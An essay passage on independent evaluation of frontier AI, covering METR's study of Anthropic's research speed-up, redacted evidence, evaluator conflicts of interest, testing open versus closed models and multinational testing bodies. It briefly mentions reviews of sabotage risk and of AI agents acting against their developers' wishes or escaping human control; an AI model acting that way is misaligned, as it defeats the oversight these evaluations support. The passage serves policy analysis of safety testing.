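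On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

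METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from Anthropic's main benchmark index was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. An evaluator that wanted a more striking result could have left out the lower figures.

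METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

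The public statement was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading, and METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had some grounds for caution, because it thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the problem. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

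Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

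Because of that right, readers know that evidence is missing, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer must. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access might have read it differently, so a private check would be valuable even though nothing in the report concerns weapons.

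In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Evaluators don't yet have settled methods for assessing whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private partly because accountants broadly agree on how to interpret them. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so they need to show more of their evidence.

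Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

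Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic, but his "No" goes too far. METR has criticized the company more than once despite depending on it for access. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," partly because of a weak staff survey. That criticism could have put METR's access at risk, so it is stronger evidence of its independence than METR's agreement that the July risk was low.

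Evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, though, and the pace of a company's research is probably a more sensitive commercial secret. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had given METR both the redacted and the full drafts of its risk report, so the reviewers could see what had been cut.

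### When the developer refuses to cooperate

METR could work at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The EU code relies on developers to sign it, and a court in Illinois would have little power over a company with no business in the United States. If a developer ignores all these arrangements, an outsider's options depend mainly on whether the model's weights are public.

| Requirement | Open-weight model | Closed model |
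|---|---|---|
| No stake in the company or its competitors | Possible | Possible |
| Funding the developer cannot withdraw | Possible | Possible, but the developer can cut off access |
| Appointment by someone else | Possible | Possible |
| Freedom to choose tests | Almost complete, including retraining the model | Limited to what the public service allows |
| Right to publish | Possible | Possible, with more legal risk |
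| Tests and models fixed in advance | Possible, since everyone can keep the same file | The developer can change the model at any time |
| Equal treatment | Possible | Only with the developer's safeguards on |
| Private check of hazardous results | A second laboratory can repeat the tests | A second laboratory can only regrade saved answers |

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can meet every requirement without the developer's help. However, it cannot learn what the developer tested in private, and it usually cannot begin until the weights are public. By then, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The evaluator's findings can help others prepare defences but will come too late to stop the release.

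Large models are also expensive to run and retrain. OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight gpt-oss models by retraining them. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because, it said, the necessary infrastructure and skill were "not commonly available outside of major AI labs." If that is still true, the best-equipped testers of an open-weight Chinese model are its developer's competitors. Public funding for computing would help more here than another rule about conflicts of interest.

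A closed model is harder to evaluate independently. An evaluator could use the public interface, as Fangcun AI did with DeepSeek, but the developer could recognize the account and block it or give it a more cautious version of the model. The evaluator could use several accounts and, as the colleges did in Gujarat, repeat some tests unannounced. This would make it easier to detect whether the developer had substituted a different version.

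An outside evaluator cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards, so a model that fails a task may still have the capability being tested. The evaluator can sometimes show that the model is dangerous by getting a successful answer, which proves the capability exists, but can almost never show that it is safe.

Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the developer's servers. A company that has not signed the EU code could store the questions and train its next model on them, since it has made no promise not to. Evaluators would have good reason to withhold their most sensitive biology questions. They can test an open-weight model on their own computers without sending the questions to the developer.

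Legal protection would help evaluators who have no agreement with a developer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop broadly agreed that outside evaluators need "safe harbors" like those available to people who look for flaws in ordinary software. But protection under American law would not shield a tester in Singapore from a lawsuit in China.

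Governments have more leverage over a company that wants to sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. This meets the requirement on appointment, which the code does not. A government could also refuse to buy any model that no independent evaluator had tested. Neither measure would affect a developer that sells only in its home country.

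### What a multinational body could add

A testing body that belonged to many countries could meet the requirements on appointment, funding and equal treatment more easily than a national one. No single government would choose its staff or control its budget, and it could test every model above a certain level of capability, wherever the developer was based.

The mix of countries would matter more than how many there are. Suppose three laboratories test the same model, their errors are independent, and the body reports the majority's verdict. A reader again starts by estimating a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. The table uses the error rates from the earlier examples of a disinterested evaluator, a rival and an evaluator friendly to the developer.

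| The three laboratories | Probability of danger after a "dangerous" majority |
|---|---|
| Three disinterested | 90% |
| One rival, one friendly, one disinterested | 80% |
| One rival, two disinterested | 71% |
| Two rivals, one disinterested | 45% |

Having one rival among three laboratories cancels most of the benefit of using three, because the panel achieves 71% and one disinterested laboratory achieves 69% alone. Replacing one of the panel's two disinterested laboratories with a friendly one raises the figure to 80%, because the friendly laboratory rarely joins the rival in a false alarm. A Chinese laboratory, even a biased one, could therefore make a multinational verdict on a Chinese model more convincing. A panel made up of the United States and its allies would be closer to the last row of the table.

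Neither the US nor the Chinese government would give the other its questions about biological weapons, but with an open-weight model neither would need to. Each could write its own questions, run them in its own country on the same model weights, and give the body only the scores and the hash it had published beforehand. Laboratories in countries with no leading AI company could then privately check a sample of each side's work, if both sides agreed on which laboratories to trust.

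Such a body would need a rule that no single member can block a report. Otherwise, an order like the one that reportedly silenced CAISI in June 2026 could silence it too. Its members might also agree only on easy tests. And neutrality doesn't guarantee competence, as EuroSafeAI's garbled grades from Zurich showed.

### The cost in expertise, speed and access

Few people can write a hard exam on weapons biology or retrain a leading model, and many of those who can have worked for a developer. The Frontier Model Forum says there are few experts who combine testing skill with knowledge of a dangerous field. The Forum has an interest in rules that let its members choose their own assessors, but the shortage is real. A ban on anyone with past ties to the industry would leave some evaluators without the expertise to do the work, and an all-clear from an evaluator who lacks expertise can be worse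 than one from an evaluator who is biased.

Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing systems in other industries. Government bodies or government-appointed private auditors tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive, but too much government involvement can make auditing less efficient. They also warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, since testers can do much of the work on biological risk without classified information, which somewhat widens the pool of possible evaluators.

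An evaluator could also have former employees of AI companies write questions and set up the models, while people without such ties decide which tests to run and what to conclude. Graders could mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This arrangement would not remove the bias towards a familiar style that Bansal and Maini describe, but the evaluator would lose little expertise.

The rules on evaluators' past employment should be public and apply equally to every company. Without written rules, politicians can treat one company's former staff as compromised and another's as experienced, as may have happened when Collin Burns lost his job at CAISI.

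Critics can also fairly object that independent evaluation is slow. Cisco published its test of R1 eleven days after the model's release, while METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when harm could come soon and no good tests exist, whoever is quickest should develop them. Security companies and rival developers will often be quickest, so an independent evaluator could treat their reports as early warnings and check them. It could save time by preparing its tests, staff and computing before a release, and by publishing a short result before the details.

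The objection about access is strongest for closed models. METR saw Anthropic's private report partly because it accepted the company's right to redact. That was probably a good decision, because an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything might have seen nothing, and the public would then not have learned that the August report understated the acceleration.

Evaluators of an open-weight model do not have to negotiate with the developer for access, because the weights are already public. They therefore keep that access even if they publish a harsh report.
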